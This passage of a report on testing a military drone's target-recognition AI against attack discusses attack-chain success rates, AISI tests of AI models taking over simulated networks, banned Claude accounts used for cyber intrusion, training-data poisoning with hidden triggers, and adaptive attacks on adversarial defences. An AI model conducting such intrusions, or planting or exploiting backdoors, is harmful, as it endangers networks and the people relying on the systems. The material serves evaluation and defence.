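Here P(2 | 1) means the probability that step 2 succeeds given that step 1 has succeeded. Separate tests usually measure P(2) instead, the success rate of an attacker who starts step 2 with nothing. The difference can be large:

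| Situation | Calculation | Chance that the chain works |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent steps, each at 50% | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 6% |
| The first success raises the other three to 90% | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 36% |
| The first success alerts the defenders, and the other three fall to 20% | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.4% |
| Access succeeds 5% of the time, then poisoning 80% | 0.05 × 0.8 | 4% |

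Separate tests could give the same four results of 50% in each of the first three rows. The second row might describe an attacker who first steals the model. Practising on the copy makes every later step easier, so the chain works about six times as often as the separate results suggest. In the third row, the theft sets off an alarm and the contractor tightens its security, so the separate results make the attack look far more dangerous than it is.

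The last row shows how a white card can make a headline figure misleading. When testers get access to the training data through a white card, the trigger works in 80% of the retrained models. If real intruders reach the data in only 5% of attempts, the whole attack works 4% of the time. A report that gives only the 80% may lead readers to think that an enemy would probably succeed.

A 4% chance of success is still a significant risk if an enemy can try repeatedly. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one will work is 56%, and it may be higher if the enemy revises a failed step between attempts.

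White cards are useful here if the team reports the two rates separately. A team that always ran the whole chain would reach the training data about once in 20 attempts and learn almost nothing about poisoning. Starting in the middle with a white card lets it measure the later step properly, but the declared access has to match what the earlier step would really provide. If a stolen login opens one folder of images and the white card grants the entire training set, the 80% is also too high.

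### Steps completed and chains completed on a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has published results that separate how far a model gets through an attack chain from whether it completes the chain. In these tests, the AI model attacks an ordinary computer network. The results are therefore evidence about how to measure attack chains, but they don't show how well an AI system like the drone's resists attack.

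The network, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines. The planned attack on it has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. The steps depend on one another. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the model starts without login details and has to steal them to move through the network.

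In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. Three months later, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The table combines the April results with those in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Whole chains completed |
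|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Most capable American models, summer 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps (69%) but finished the whole chain in only three of its ten attempts (30%), so the other seven must have stopped at about step 18 on average. Opus 4.6 and Kimi K3 were only one step apart, yet one of them never took over the network and the other did so once. With ten attempts each, that difference could easily be luck.

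Small improvements at each step make a large difference over a long chain. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model that finishes the chain three times in ten would succeed at about 96% of the steps it reaches, and one that finishes seven times in ten would succeed at about 99%. A tester who looked at each step separately might consider those rates almost the same.

The average number of steps completed is still worth reporting. Before April, no model had completed a chain, and only the step count could show which ones were getting closer. Engineers can also use it to help find where attacks stop, but they can't tell from a low count why. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether one step was too difficult or the model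 had trouble sustaining a long plan. A tester could investigate by starting a new run just after the step where the model stalled.

A failure early in an attack chain can hide how a model would have done on later steps. Mythos Preview initially failed on Cooling Tower, a second network designed to test attacks on industrial equipment. AISI warned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck on the office computers that came first. AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of the model completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

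Attackers can also rank differently on separate tasks than on chains. On AISI's narrow tasks, each of which tests a specific skill, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6. On the simulated networks, its performance was closer to that of the older Opus 4.5. AISI considers the network comparison weaker evidence because it has few networks to test on. Irregular, which sells evaluations of this kind, has also seen models do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence.

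The completion rates apply to conditions that favour the attacker. The attacker already has a foothold in the network, nobody is defending it, and alarms have no consequences. Like the 80% in the poisoning example, the 3 in 10 is therefore a success rate for attackers who have already gained access.

AISI's newest test shows how easily a result can leave out the first step. The test, Zero Energy, is a better-protected network with no planted route, so it has no fixed list of steps to count. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) says the models received only an objective, which was to gain control of the research department's Windows systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

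However, a configuration error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on the edge of the network. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the counts as 12 of 12 and 11 of 11, and quotes AISI's statement that the runs began from "a position of assumed compromise". The error acted as an unplanned white card. The 23 successes are strong evidence about what the models can do inside that network with no human defenders, but they don't show how often the models would have got in. AISI plans to run separate tests starting outside and inside the network, which would give a rate for each part of the chain.

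### Breadth and risk among banned accounts

Records of real misuse can also be used to check whether counting techniques identifies the most serious attackers. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 Claude accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched the recorded activity to ATT&CK and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100.

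The score gives up to 35 points for the attacker's intent, skill and attempts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could contribute to the harm, and up to 30 for actual or potential consequences. The correlation between the number of techniques and the score was 0.27, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring 0.27 gives 0.07, so differences in the number of techniques account for only about 7% of the variation in scores.

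The median account used 16 techniques. The account with the highest score, 100, belonged to a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, which ran an espionage campaign against companies and governments in several countries. It used 30 techniques under 13 tactics, but several accounts with low scores used more than 30. Guru and colleagues attribute the group's high score to how it connected the techniques. The group built software that let Claude carry out much of the attack, including breaking in through a public web server, collecting login details inside, and using them to move through the victim's cloud systems. ATT&CK has entries for the individual actions but none for an AI agent that directs the whole sequence.

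Some techniques were more informative than the total. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others in a network) averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Lateral movement relies on access an attacker has already gained, so the higher score fits the idea that later steps in an attack chain deserve particular attention.

The study has serious limits as evidence about coverage. It uses one company's data, and the researchers chose accounts with enough detail to map. An attacker may also have used many techniques without Claude's help, which would not appear in the data. The score is Anthropic's own, and Claude grades one of its components, the attacker's technical sophistication. Guru and colleagues explain that the score measures how concerning a case of AI-assisted misuse is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.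 The correlation therefore can't show whether attackers who use more techniques succeed more often.

The study also compares attackers with one another, while a red team's coverage describes a test. A team that tries 30 techniques may well learn more than one that tries 16. The study does support a narrower warning, that a programme office shouldn't assume the red team with the most techniques has imitated the most dangerous enemy.

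### Recording chains with Attack Flow

A heatmap cannot show which technique led to which. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense began a project to fill this gap because, according to its *Attack Flow v3* (2022), defenders often track one action at a time, while adversaries usually use several in sequence. The Center's *Attack Flow v2.2.7* (2022) defines the result, Attack Flow, as a language for describing how attackers combine and order techniques to achieve their goals. The language comes with a graphical tool for drawing these sequences.

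The current version of Attack Flow dates from July 2025. Haase, Carenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Vizualize, Understand, and Share with Attack Flow 3*, explain that users can automatically turn a recorded flow into an ATT&CK matrix, and that the release includes a guide for red teams. The conversion loses the order of the steps. The plans with three and nine chains would both fill all 12 cells of the matrix, so it would not show which plan the team had followed. It makes sense to keep the flows as the main record, because a red team can draw the heatmap from them later.

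Flows can also help decide what to fix. In *Purple Teaming with Attack Flow*, Tan recommends concentrating on chokepoints and techniques at the start of a flow instead of trying to defend against every technique. In the drone example, all poisoning chains might pass through the contractor's retraining process, whether the attacker steals a password or bribes a supplier. A good check on the data there could stop all of them, whereas fixing one route in would leave the others open.

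For testing, the flow needs some extra information about each step. A record of the hidden-trigger attack might look like this, with invented results:

| Step | What it gives the next step | How the team tested it | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal a data supplier's login | Access to the training images | Carried out | 1 of 20 attempts |
| Plant altered images | A model with a hidden trigger | Access white-carded | 8 of 10 retrained models |
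| Pass the acceptance tests | A tampered model in service | Carried out with the 8 tampered models | 7 of 8 models |
| Show the marking to the camera | A missed vehicle | Flown with a tampered model | 12 of 20 passes |

The team tested each later step with the output of the previous step already in place, so the programme office can multiply the four rates to get 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.875 × 0.6, or about 2%. This estimate is very uncertain, mainly because of the first step. One success in 20 attempts is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 25%, which by itself puts the chance for the whole chain between about 0.05% and 10%. If the programme office can pay for more trials, it will learn most by running them on the login.

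## Adversaries who adapt to the defence

More trials of the login theft would give a better estimate for an intruder who always uses the same method. But an intruder who fails will usually study the defence to find out why, then change the attack. The 2% estimate for the hidden-trigger chain could therefore be too low for this kind of adaptive adversary.

### Scripted and adaptive tests

In a scripted test, the team chooses its attacks before it sees the defence and doesn't change them. In an adaptive test, the team studies the defence and uses the result of each attempt to revise its attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence has been completely specified. The attacker may use any knowledge of the defence that the threat model allows. A threat model states what the attacker can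 know and do.

*The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) uses "adaptive" narrowly, for an attack that keeps changing during the encounter. It calls an attack "adapted" if the attacker fits it to a defence once and then leaves it unchanged. An enemy that captures a drone and designs a camouflage pattern against it at home has an adapted attack, while one that repaints its trucks after every strike has an adaptive attack.

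Let s(a, D) be the probability that attack a succeeds against defence D. For a list of n attacks, a₁ to aₙ, a tester could report three different scores:

average score = [s(a₁, D) + … + s(aₙ, D)] ÷ n

best listed score = the largest of s(a₁, D), …, s(aₙ, D)

adaptive score = the largest s(a, D) for any attack a in B(D)

B(D) is the set of attacks an adversary could build after studying D, with the time, money and access available. If that set includes the listed attacks, the adaptive score is at least as high as the best listed score, which is at least as high as the average.

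Suppose the red team tries 20 techniques against the drone system. Nineteen never succeed and one hides the truck 60% of the time. The average score is 3%, but an enemy who knows which technique works will succeed 60% of the time. If the team then fits that technique to the drone's camera and reaches 75%, the adaptive score is at least 75%, and could be higher because the team may have missed a better attack. An enemy who picks one of the 20 at random succeeds only 3% of the time, so the gap between the scores depends on what the enemy can find out.

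Average scores have been common in research too. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes a contest in which the organisers ran every attack against every defence and scored each defence by the number of images it classified correctly. A defence that one attack defeated completely could still do well if the other attacks were weak. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports results for a model that classified 89% of images correctly under one attack, 36% under another and none under the other two. Its average accuracy was 31%, but an attacker who chose either of the last two attacks would reduce its accuracy to zero.

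Athalye and colleagues recommend counting the most successful attack on each image, which can give a higher success rate than any single attack. If two patterns each hide a different half of the trucks, an attacker who can match the pattern to the truck hides them all. Matching them is easy with stored images, because the attacker can try both patterns on a copy of the model. An army has to paint its trucks before the drone arrives, so the success rate of the best single pattern may be more realistic for painted patterns.

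### Published defences under attack

Image classifiers are the closest public case to target recognition, and researchers have repeatedly re-tested defences that their inventors had declared strong. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, each of which was claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven of the nine relied on disrupting the model's gradients, which most attacks use to decide how to change an image. This made the usual attacks fail, but the model was still easy to fool. Using attacks fitted to each defence, the researchers defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

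| Defence | Accuracy under attack, as claimed | Accuracy under the fitted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Transforming the image before classifying it | over 60% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding of colours | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, which tries to clean the image | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | 33% | 0% |

The rows use different images and different limits on the attacker, so they don't show which defence was best. The inventors of random resizing had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". The two remaining defences relied on adversarial training, in which engineers train the model on attacked images. Athalye and colleagues could not push the accuracy of these two below what their inventors had claimed, and one of them kept an accuracy of 47%. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a true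 accuracy of 30%, down from the 80% first measured. This was worse than adversarial training alone, because the engineers had trained the model against a weak attack.

The same paper lists five warning signs that a defence is only disrupting gradients, and cautions that they may not identify every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers then began to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, which they are not. Readers can also mistake a coverage map for a sufficient test.

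By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive test, up from almost none in 2017 and about a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose 13 of these defences and got past all of them without needing new tools. A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one, so the word "adaptive" in a test report isn't enough to show that a defence was properly tested.

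One of the 13 defences, k-Winners Take All (k-WTA), deliberately disrupts gradients. Its inventors claimed 50% accuracy under attack for a version with adversarial training, and Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0.16%. A second defence was claimed to detect 71% of attacked images. It detected 17% in one setting and 10% in another against the first attack the researchers fitted to it, and none after they revised the attack once more. Results from the first fitted attack alone would have been much closer to the truth than the original claim, but still too favourable.

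A programme office can't use these studies to estimate what proportion of military defences would fail, because Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, and both teams had full access to the models. But the defences' inventors were specialists who had tried to test their own work properly, and a contractor's testers could easily make the same mistakes. Nasr and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2025 for language models, where adaptive attacks got past most of the defences they examined.

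### Where robustness stands in 2026

Adversarial training has produced real gains since 2018. Researchers compare models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack. In one common test, the attacker may change each colour value in a small photograph by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is hard for a person to see. Croce and Hein measured 44% accuracy for an influential 2018 model under this test. *Auto-ART* (2026) uses several models that score between 63% and 66% in a March 2026 copy of the leaderboard, so they still get at least a third of the attacked images wrong.

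Classifiers are harder to defend on larger photographs. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) includes results for eleven classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in many categories. They classified 70% to 79% of ordinary images correctly, but only 39% to 54% under AutoAttack, even though the changes to the images were half as large as in the test on small photographs.

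Object detectors are closer to the drone system because they have to find objects as well as name them. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defences against adversarial patches, which are patterns an attacker can print and place on an object. They tested the defences with 13 methods of making patches and 11 detectors, on the task of finding pedestrians. The table gives average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a detector finds more people with fewer false alarms.

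| Defence | Mean score under attack | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 77 | 56 |
| PAD | 76 | 41 |
| NAPGuard | 76 | 47 |
| LGS | 72 | 30 |
| Zmask | 57 | 6 |

The mean score without a defence was 31. The top three defences have mean scores within one point of each other, but their lowest scores differ by up to 15 points. A buyer who saw only the means would have little reason to prefer NutNet, but an enemy would look for the combination where PAD scores 41.

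When Zheng and colleagues tailored attacks to the defences, several of the defences became much weaker, and PAD was among those that held up best. PAD takes about 30 seconds to process an image, which rules it out for live drone video. It also did worse than many of the others against printed patches in front of a real camera, because it tended to mistake people for patches. The study also tested two certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed. The proof covers adaptive attacks too, but an enemy can ignore the limits it assumes on the number and size of patches.

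Attacks on aerial cameras have had mixed results outdoors. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) designed patches with full knowledge of the detector. In simulation, strips placed around the vehicle worked best, reducing the detector's confidence by 86% on average. With printed patches and real vehicles, a sheet on the roof worked better. A red team that picks its attack in simulation and never revises it could therefore use the weaker attack in its field tests.

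Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, limited their roof decals to colours that their printer could reproduce. They found no effect outdoors, but the test was too small to rule out the 12.1% success rate that their simulation had predicted, since its upper bound was 13.3%. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), by contrast, camouflage succeeded 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the type of detector, but it was tested on a 1:18 scale model of a vehicle, which is much easier to wrap and photograph than a truck under a drone.

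These experiments may overstate the threat from an enemy who knows nothing about the detector. But they may understate the threat from a persistent enemy, because the researchers designed their patterns on a computer before taking them outside, whereas an army could keep revising a pattern after seeing it fail.

### The case for standard attacks

Adaptive testing is expensive. A skilled team may find an attack that another team would miss, and nobody can repeat a search exactly. If one contractor's system falls to an adaptive attack and another's survives, the buyer may have learned only that the first system faced a more skilled team.

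AutoAttack avoids these problems. It runs four different attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 models from recent papers and got a lower accuracy than the papers had reported for all but one. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. They did not fit the attacks to any defence, which suggests that a good scripted test can expose many false claims with little effort.

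A standard suite gives a lower bound on the attacker's success, because an enemy can run the same suite, but an enemy who adapts to the defence may do better. AutoAttack left a k-WTA model with 18.5% accuracy, whereas an attack that Tramèr and colleagues fitted to the defence left one with 0.16%. The two teams seem to have used different versions of the model, so the comparison is rough, but a buyer who stopped at AutoAttack would have thought the defence still had some value. Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack, their suite, as a minimal test.

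RobustBench deals with this by publishing two figures for each defence. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard lists the defence's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any evaluation has established. A military report could do the same, using a standard suite to compare systems and an adaptive test to look for worse failures.

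AutoAttack would only partly test the drone system, because it alters stored images and doesn't cover physical changes such as paint on a truck. Zheng and colleagues' collection of 94 types of patches shows what a suite for printed attacks might look like, although it was made for pedestrian detection. A contractor could also train its model on any suite it sees in advance.

AI may reduce the specialist work that adaptive testing requires. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody could automate this testing, because each defence needs its own attack. Several of the same researchers later built a benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), to see whether language models could do it. One AI agent broke 75% of defences written as student exercises but only 13% of real ones. A stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. AI models have become much better at programming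 since those results, from March 2025, so a red team should try current models before assuming that the work needs a specialist. The benchmark covers digital attacks, and somebody would still have to run the test flights.

### Recording how hard the team tried

A report can make an adaptive test easier to judge by setting a budget in advance, stating what access the team had, and recording every revision. Here is a possible record for one painted pattern, with invented results:

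| Stage | Change to the attack | Staff hours so far | Queries to the model so far | Truck missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted attack | None: published pattern, chosen before the team saw the defence | 40 | 0 | 1 of 20 passes |
| First revision | New pattern, designed on a copy of the model | 160 | 20,000 | 5 of 20 passes |
| Second revision | New position, chosen after reviewing the video | 240 | 35,000 | 10 of 20 passes |
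| Final check | None: same attack on new days and vehicles | 280 | 35,000 | 14 of 40 passes |
| Control | Ordinary paint over the same area | 280 | 35,000 | 1 of 40 passes |

The main result is that revision raised the success rate from 5% to 35%. The team shouldn't report the 50% from the second revision, because it kept that version partly for doing well in those 20 passes, and some of that success was probably luck. Once the team stops changing the attack, it can run new passes and apply the usual statistics for a fixed attack. Fourteen successes in 40 passes are compatible with a true rate of roughly 20% to 50%.

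The control shows how often the detector would miss a truck with any large painted area. For this reason, Shrestha and colleagues compared every attack to a decal of the same size. They found that much of the apparent success against detectors came from adding an object.

The team uses 140 of its 300 trials on a single technique for this record, so it can revise only the few attacks that could do the most harm.

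Athalye and colleagues consider it meaningless to limit an attacker's computing power artificially, because a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no stronger than one that takes one second. This is a good reason to give the red team plenty of computing time, which a state can easily buy. The argument does not apply to limits on flights, access to the real model or information about earlier failures, because an enemy may be short of all three.

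If the attack still fails after every revision, the team should report only that it found no successful attack within the stated budget. A success is much easier to check, because another government team can be given the final pattern and fly it again without repeating the search.

A programme office can check how much the result depends on skill by giving two teams the same budget. If one team reaches 35% and the other 5%, the office should plan for at least 35%, since the enemy may also have skilled people. The large difference would also suggest that a third team might do better still.

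### What a battlefield opponent could learn

An army under surveillance can't normally test thousands of images on an enemy drone's model and see the outputs. It may learn only that a truck painted to fool the model survived the day, which could be because the pattern worked, clouds hid the truck or the enemy had a more important target. Such results are also few and arrive late.

An attacker with few queries may struggle to adapt. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022) points out that the attacker first has to discover what the defence is, which uses up queries. With a budget of 100 queries, attacks that ignored the paper's defence left the model with 81% accuracy, and two adapted versions left it with 63% and 57%. A modified defence kept about 76% even against the adapted attacks. The defence's inventors ran these tests themselves, and the history of such claims is a reason for caution.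 Even 100 queries would also be a lot for an attacker who needs a truck for each one.

In the earlier example, one of 20 techniques works 60% of the time. An enemy who tries each technique three times needs 60 attempts and has a 94% chance of seeing that one work at least once. If the enemy can judge the outcome of five attempts a week, this takes 12 weeks. If the contractor retrains the model every eight weeks, the model will change before the enemy finishes, although an attack that worked on the old model may still work on the new one.

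*Adaptive Attacker Strategy Development Against Moving Target Cyber Defenses* (2014) simulated network attackers who adapt to a defence that keeps switching between platforms. For the defence that maximises diversity, the most important factor was the time an attacker needs to create a working attack relative to the length of the encounter. In war, an encounter with one drone may last minutes, but the same model could fly over the same enemy for years.

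The enemy can also learn to attack a model without practising on the battlefield. A drone that crashes and is captured may contain the model, which the enemy could then practise on in a workshop. An enemy without the real model could practise on a similar one, but Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best attacks designed on a substitute typically succeed less than half the time against the intended model.

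The red team's budget should match the opponent that the programme office expects:

| Opponent | What the opponent can use | Budget for the red team |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the system briefly | Public information and similar models | A surrogate, and no results from the real system before the final flights |
| Faces it for three months | The same, plus about 60 uncertain observations | A surrogate and 60 outcomes, which the test controller releases in delayed batches |
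| Has captured a drone or stolen the model | The model and camera | Full access, plenty of computing time and several rounds of flights |

A team with too small a budget may make a weak system look safe. Too large a budget can lead the office to reject a useful system over an attack that no likely enemy could develop in time. If the office can't tell from intelligence which opponent to expect, it is better to run the full-access test first. If the full-access team fails after a serious effort, less informed opponents will probably fail too. If it succeeds, the office can give a second team the more limited budget and find out how much the attack depends on having the model.

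## What United States defence test rules ask for

Department-wide rules limit an American programme office's choice of opponent and tests. They govern how testers select attacks, how freely they may adapt them and what they must report. Three public documents are directly relevant to the drone system.

The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), Manual 5000.103, took effect on 25 February 2026. (The Department of Defense now uses the name Department of War.) The manual covers developmental testing of all the department's systems against cyber attack, whether the contractor or the government runs the tests.

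Department of Defense Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation*, took effect on 9 December 2024. It covers operational and live-fire tests of systems that contain AI. Live-fire tests include checks on whether a system survives attack. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the drone's vehicle recogniser does. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning.

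The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives government test teams advice rather than rules.

Neither manual names ATT&CK or ATLAS, and neither sets a minimum share of techniques that a red team must try. An office that wants a minimum has to write it into its own test strategy or contract. The manuals set out what the department asks for, so they are not evidence of how programmes comply.

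### What a cyber test plan must contain

Every cyber developmental test needs an approved plan. Paragraph 4.3.a of Manual 5000.103 sets 14 requirements for these plans, and several of them affect how a team can use a technique list:

| Requirement | Paragraph | Effect on a technique list |
|---|---|---|
| Include all relevant techniques that threat actors use | 4.3.a(8) | Encourages the team to make one |
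| Account for the enemy's most likely and most dangerous courses of action | 4.3.a(8) | Gives some attacks priority over others |
| Use scenarios based on the mission | 4.3.a(7) | Makes the team connect each attack to its effect |
| Define how freely the team may move through the system and adapt | 4.3.a(5) | Leaves room for attacks that are not on the list |
| Keep components in the test even if they will fail | 4.3.a(2) | Rules out one convenient reason for exclusions |
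| Add components and functions that earlier tests missed | 4.3.a(10) | Keeps old gaps in view |

The first requirement is that plans include all relevant "tactics, techniques and procedures" that open, commercial and government sources attribute to threat actors. The department doesn't prescribe a format, but testers can probably show compliance most easily by writing a list and ticking off the entries. Nobody could complete a list of every procedure, as MITRE's own staff warned in 2020, so somebody has to decide what "relevant" means. A similar judgement cut the drone team's list from 84 techniques to 28.

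The wording also refers to techniques that threat actors use, so it might not cover an attack that researchers have demonstrated against vehicle recognition but that nobody has seen an enemy attempt. The requirement to consider the most dangerous course of action partly closes this gap, since an enemy's most dangerous option may be one it has never used.

That second requirement answers the checklist criticism well. For the drone system, the most likely attack might be paint or netting, and the most dangerous might be a hidden trigger in the training data. A team that tried 27 of the 28 applicable techniques would report 96% coverage, but it would fail the requirement if it skipped the one that plants the trigger.

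The plan must define how much freedom the red team has to explore and adapt, within safety and legal limits, but the department sets no minimum. Testers must also follow the approved plan and record any deviation, with the reason and the new test conditions. If the plan allows little freedom, testers have to explain each adaptation as a deviation, and a busy team may prefer not to adapt. A plan for the drone could avoid this by letting the red team redesign its painted patterns between flights without new approval, while forbidding it to interfere with the aircraft's controls.

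### What "comprehensive coverage" refers to

Plans must combine different types of test to ensure "comprehensive coverage of the system's cybersecurity and cyber resilience requirements". This means covering the system's requirements, not the entries in an attack catalog. Elsewhere, the Department of War tells planners to consider "test coverage", risks, threats, critical functions and resources when they use earlier results. It doesn't define "test coverage" or attach a number to it.

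The difference matters because the requirements cover what happens after an attack succeeds. Testers have to measure whether the system can prevent, detect, contain and eliminate the loss of critical functions, and recover from it in the time the mission allows. Suppose the drone's crew must restore a clean model within an hour of discovering that somebody has altered it. A red team could use all 28 techniques without testing that requirement, or test it properly with one, so the percentage of techniques used can't show that the team has met the manual's standard of coverage.

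### Choosing tests by their effect on the mission

Manual 5000.103 has its own method for deciding what to test first, called a mission-based cyber risk assessment. It ranks risks by the harm a cyber attack could do to military operations. A cyber working group, which the programme manager sets up before the first request for bids, repeats the assessment as the system and the threat change.

The group starts by gathering information about the missions, the system's design, its known vulnerabilities, earlier test results, and the enemy's capabilities and motives. It then traces attack paths, the routes an attacker could take from an exposed part of the system to a function the mission depends on. In a wargame, people who know how to attack the system work through these paths with its operators, defenders and design engineers. The resulting report describes detailed attack scenarios, ranks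 the potential vulnerabilities and recommends tests. The department cites the cyber table top, a structured discussion exercise, as one way to do this.

For the drone system, part of the result might look like this invented example:

| Attack path | Effect on the mission | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Steal an image supplier's login and plant a hidden trigger | Drones miss every marked vehicle, possibly for years | Test the whole chain first |
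| Take the model from a crashed drone and design camouflage against it | Drones miss many vehicles until engineers retrain the model | Test the theft, then use the copied model to prepare flights |
| Jam the video link | Crews lose the picture for minutes and know it | Test later, during planned radio tests |
| Read maintenance records on a contractor's server | The enemy learns when aircraft are under repair | Check the server's settings and spend no flights on it |

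A heatmap could count techniques from all four rows equally. The assessment devotes most of the effort to the first two rows, because crews might not notice that the model was failing to detect vehicles.

The ranking depends on people's judgement, and the group can only rank attacks that somebody thinks of. The Department of War says assessments should "inform, and not limit" later tests, and it requires test teams to look for further vulnerabilities as well as check the assessment's conclusions. Going through a catalog such as ATLAS may remind the group of an attack it has overlooked. The result also depends partly on who is in the group, because the contractor's engineers know the design best but may be reluctant to rank a weakness in their own product highly.

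### Kill chains and attacks on AI

The manual lists 26 types of cyber test. In one, kill chain testing, a team follows a planned scenario through successive steps of an attack to produce a chosen effect. Plans must use a variety of types, but a programme doesn't have to include kill chain testing.

However, other provisions make it hard to justify testing techniques only in isolation. Testers have to assess what happens when an attacker exploits several weaknesses at once. They may divide an attack into separate events, and use simulation or software test results where running the whole attack would be too risky. But the combined data must support the evaluation as well as data from a single event would.

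The two tests that missed the hidden trigger would fail that standard because neither showed the marked truck to the tampered model. If the teams flew the tampered model, they could keep their separate events and still comply with the manual.

The department covers AI briefly. In a table of exposed elements, it tells the working group to consider poisoning of the training data and model parameters, "altered analytics", model extraction (obtaining a copy of the model or its inner workings) and "other attacks". It doesn't explain "altered analytics", which probably means tampering with the system's calculations or results. Because the group only has to "consider" these attacks, it can discuss one and decide not to test it.

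None of the 26 test types is specific to AI models. The closest match is threat hunting, whose description includes automated fuzzing to set off hidden triggers. Fuzzing may work for a malicious command in ordinary software, but with images the fuzzer would have to happen to generate the marking that acts as the trigger. A failed search would therefore be weak evidence that the model has no hidden trigger.

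The AI entries don't mention evasion attacks by name. The manual defines a cyberspace threat in terms of unauthorised access, denial of service, and the destruction, disclosure or modification of information. A truck painted to fool the model arguably does none of these, because the camera works normally and sends it an accurate picture. A cyber working group could therefore leave camouflage out in good faith, so the programme office should check that another test plan includes it.

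### What a cyber test report must contain

A coverage figure such as "71% of applicable techniques exercised" contains almost none of the information that the Department of War requires in a test report. For every attack scenario, the report must describe the techniques, how closely the team represented the threat, the evidence of success, any white cards and the impact. It must also identify the system's version and configuration, how these differed from what the team expected to test, any limits on the test and any departures from the plan.

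These rules would expose several ways to inflate a coverage figure. A reader could see that 12 of the drone team's 20 techniques ran only on a surrogate, because the report would have to describe the configuration for those tests. The reader could also see which successes depended on access the test controller had granted.

Under the manual's definition, a white card lets the team skip a step because the system is too fragile or too important to attack, because the people who commissioned the test care more about a later step, or because the team tried to break in and failed. If the drone team fails to steal a supplier's login and then gets the training images by white card, its report should record the failed theft alongside the later success. Otherwise readers may think that a defence that worked was never tested.

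The impact section of a report can include effects that the testers measured, observed, anticipated or estimated. These are different kinds of evidence, and a flight in which the drone misses a truck should carry more weight than an engineer's estimate that it would miss.

The required contents don't include the number of attempts, the hours spent or the revisions made to each attack. A team could therefore meet the reporting table's requirements after trying each technique only once. An official who wants more can cite the separate requirements for scientific test methods and quantitative analysis, but these let the programme decide how much testing to do.

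### Operational tests of AI systems

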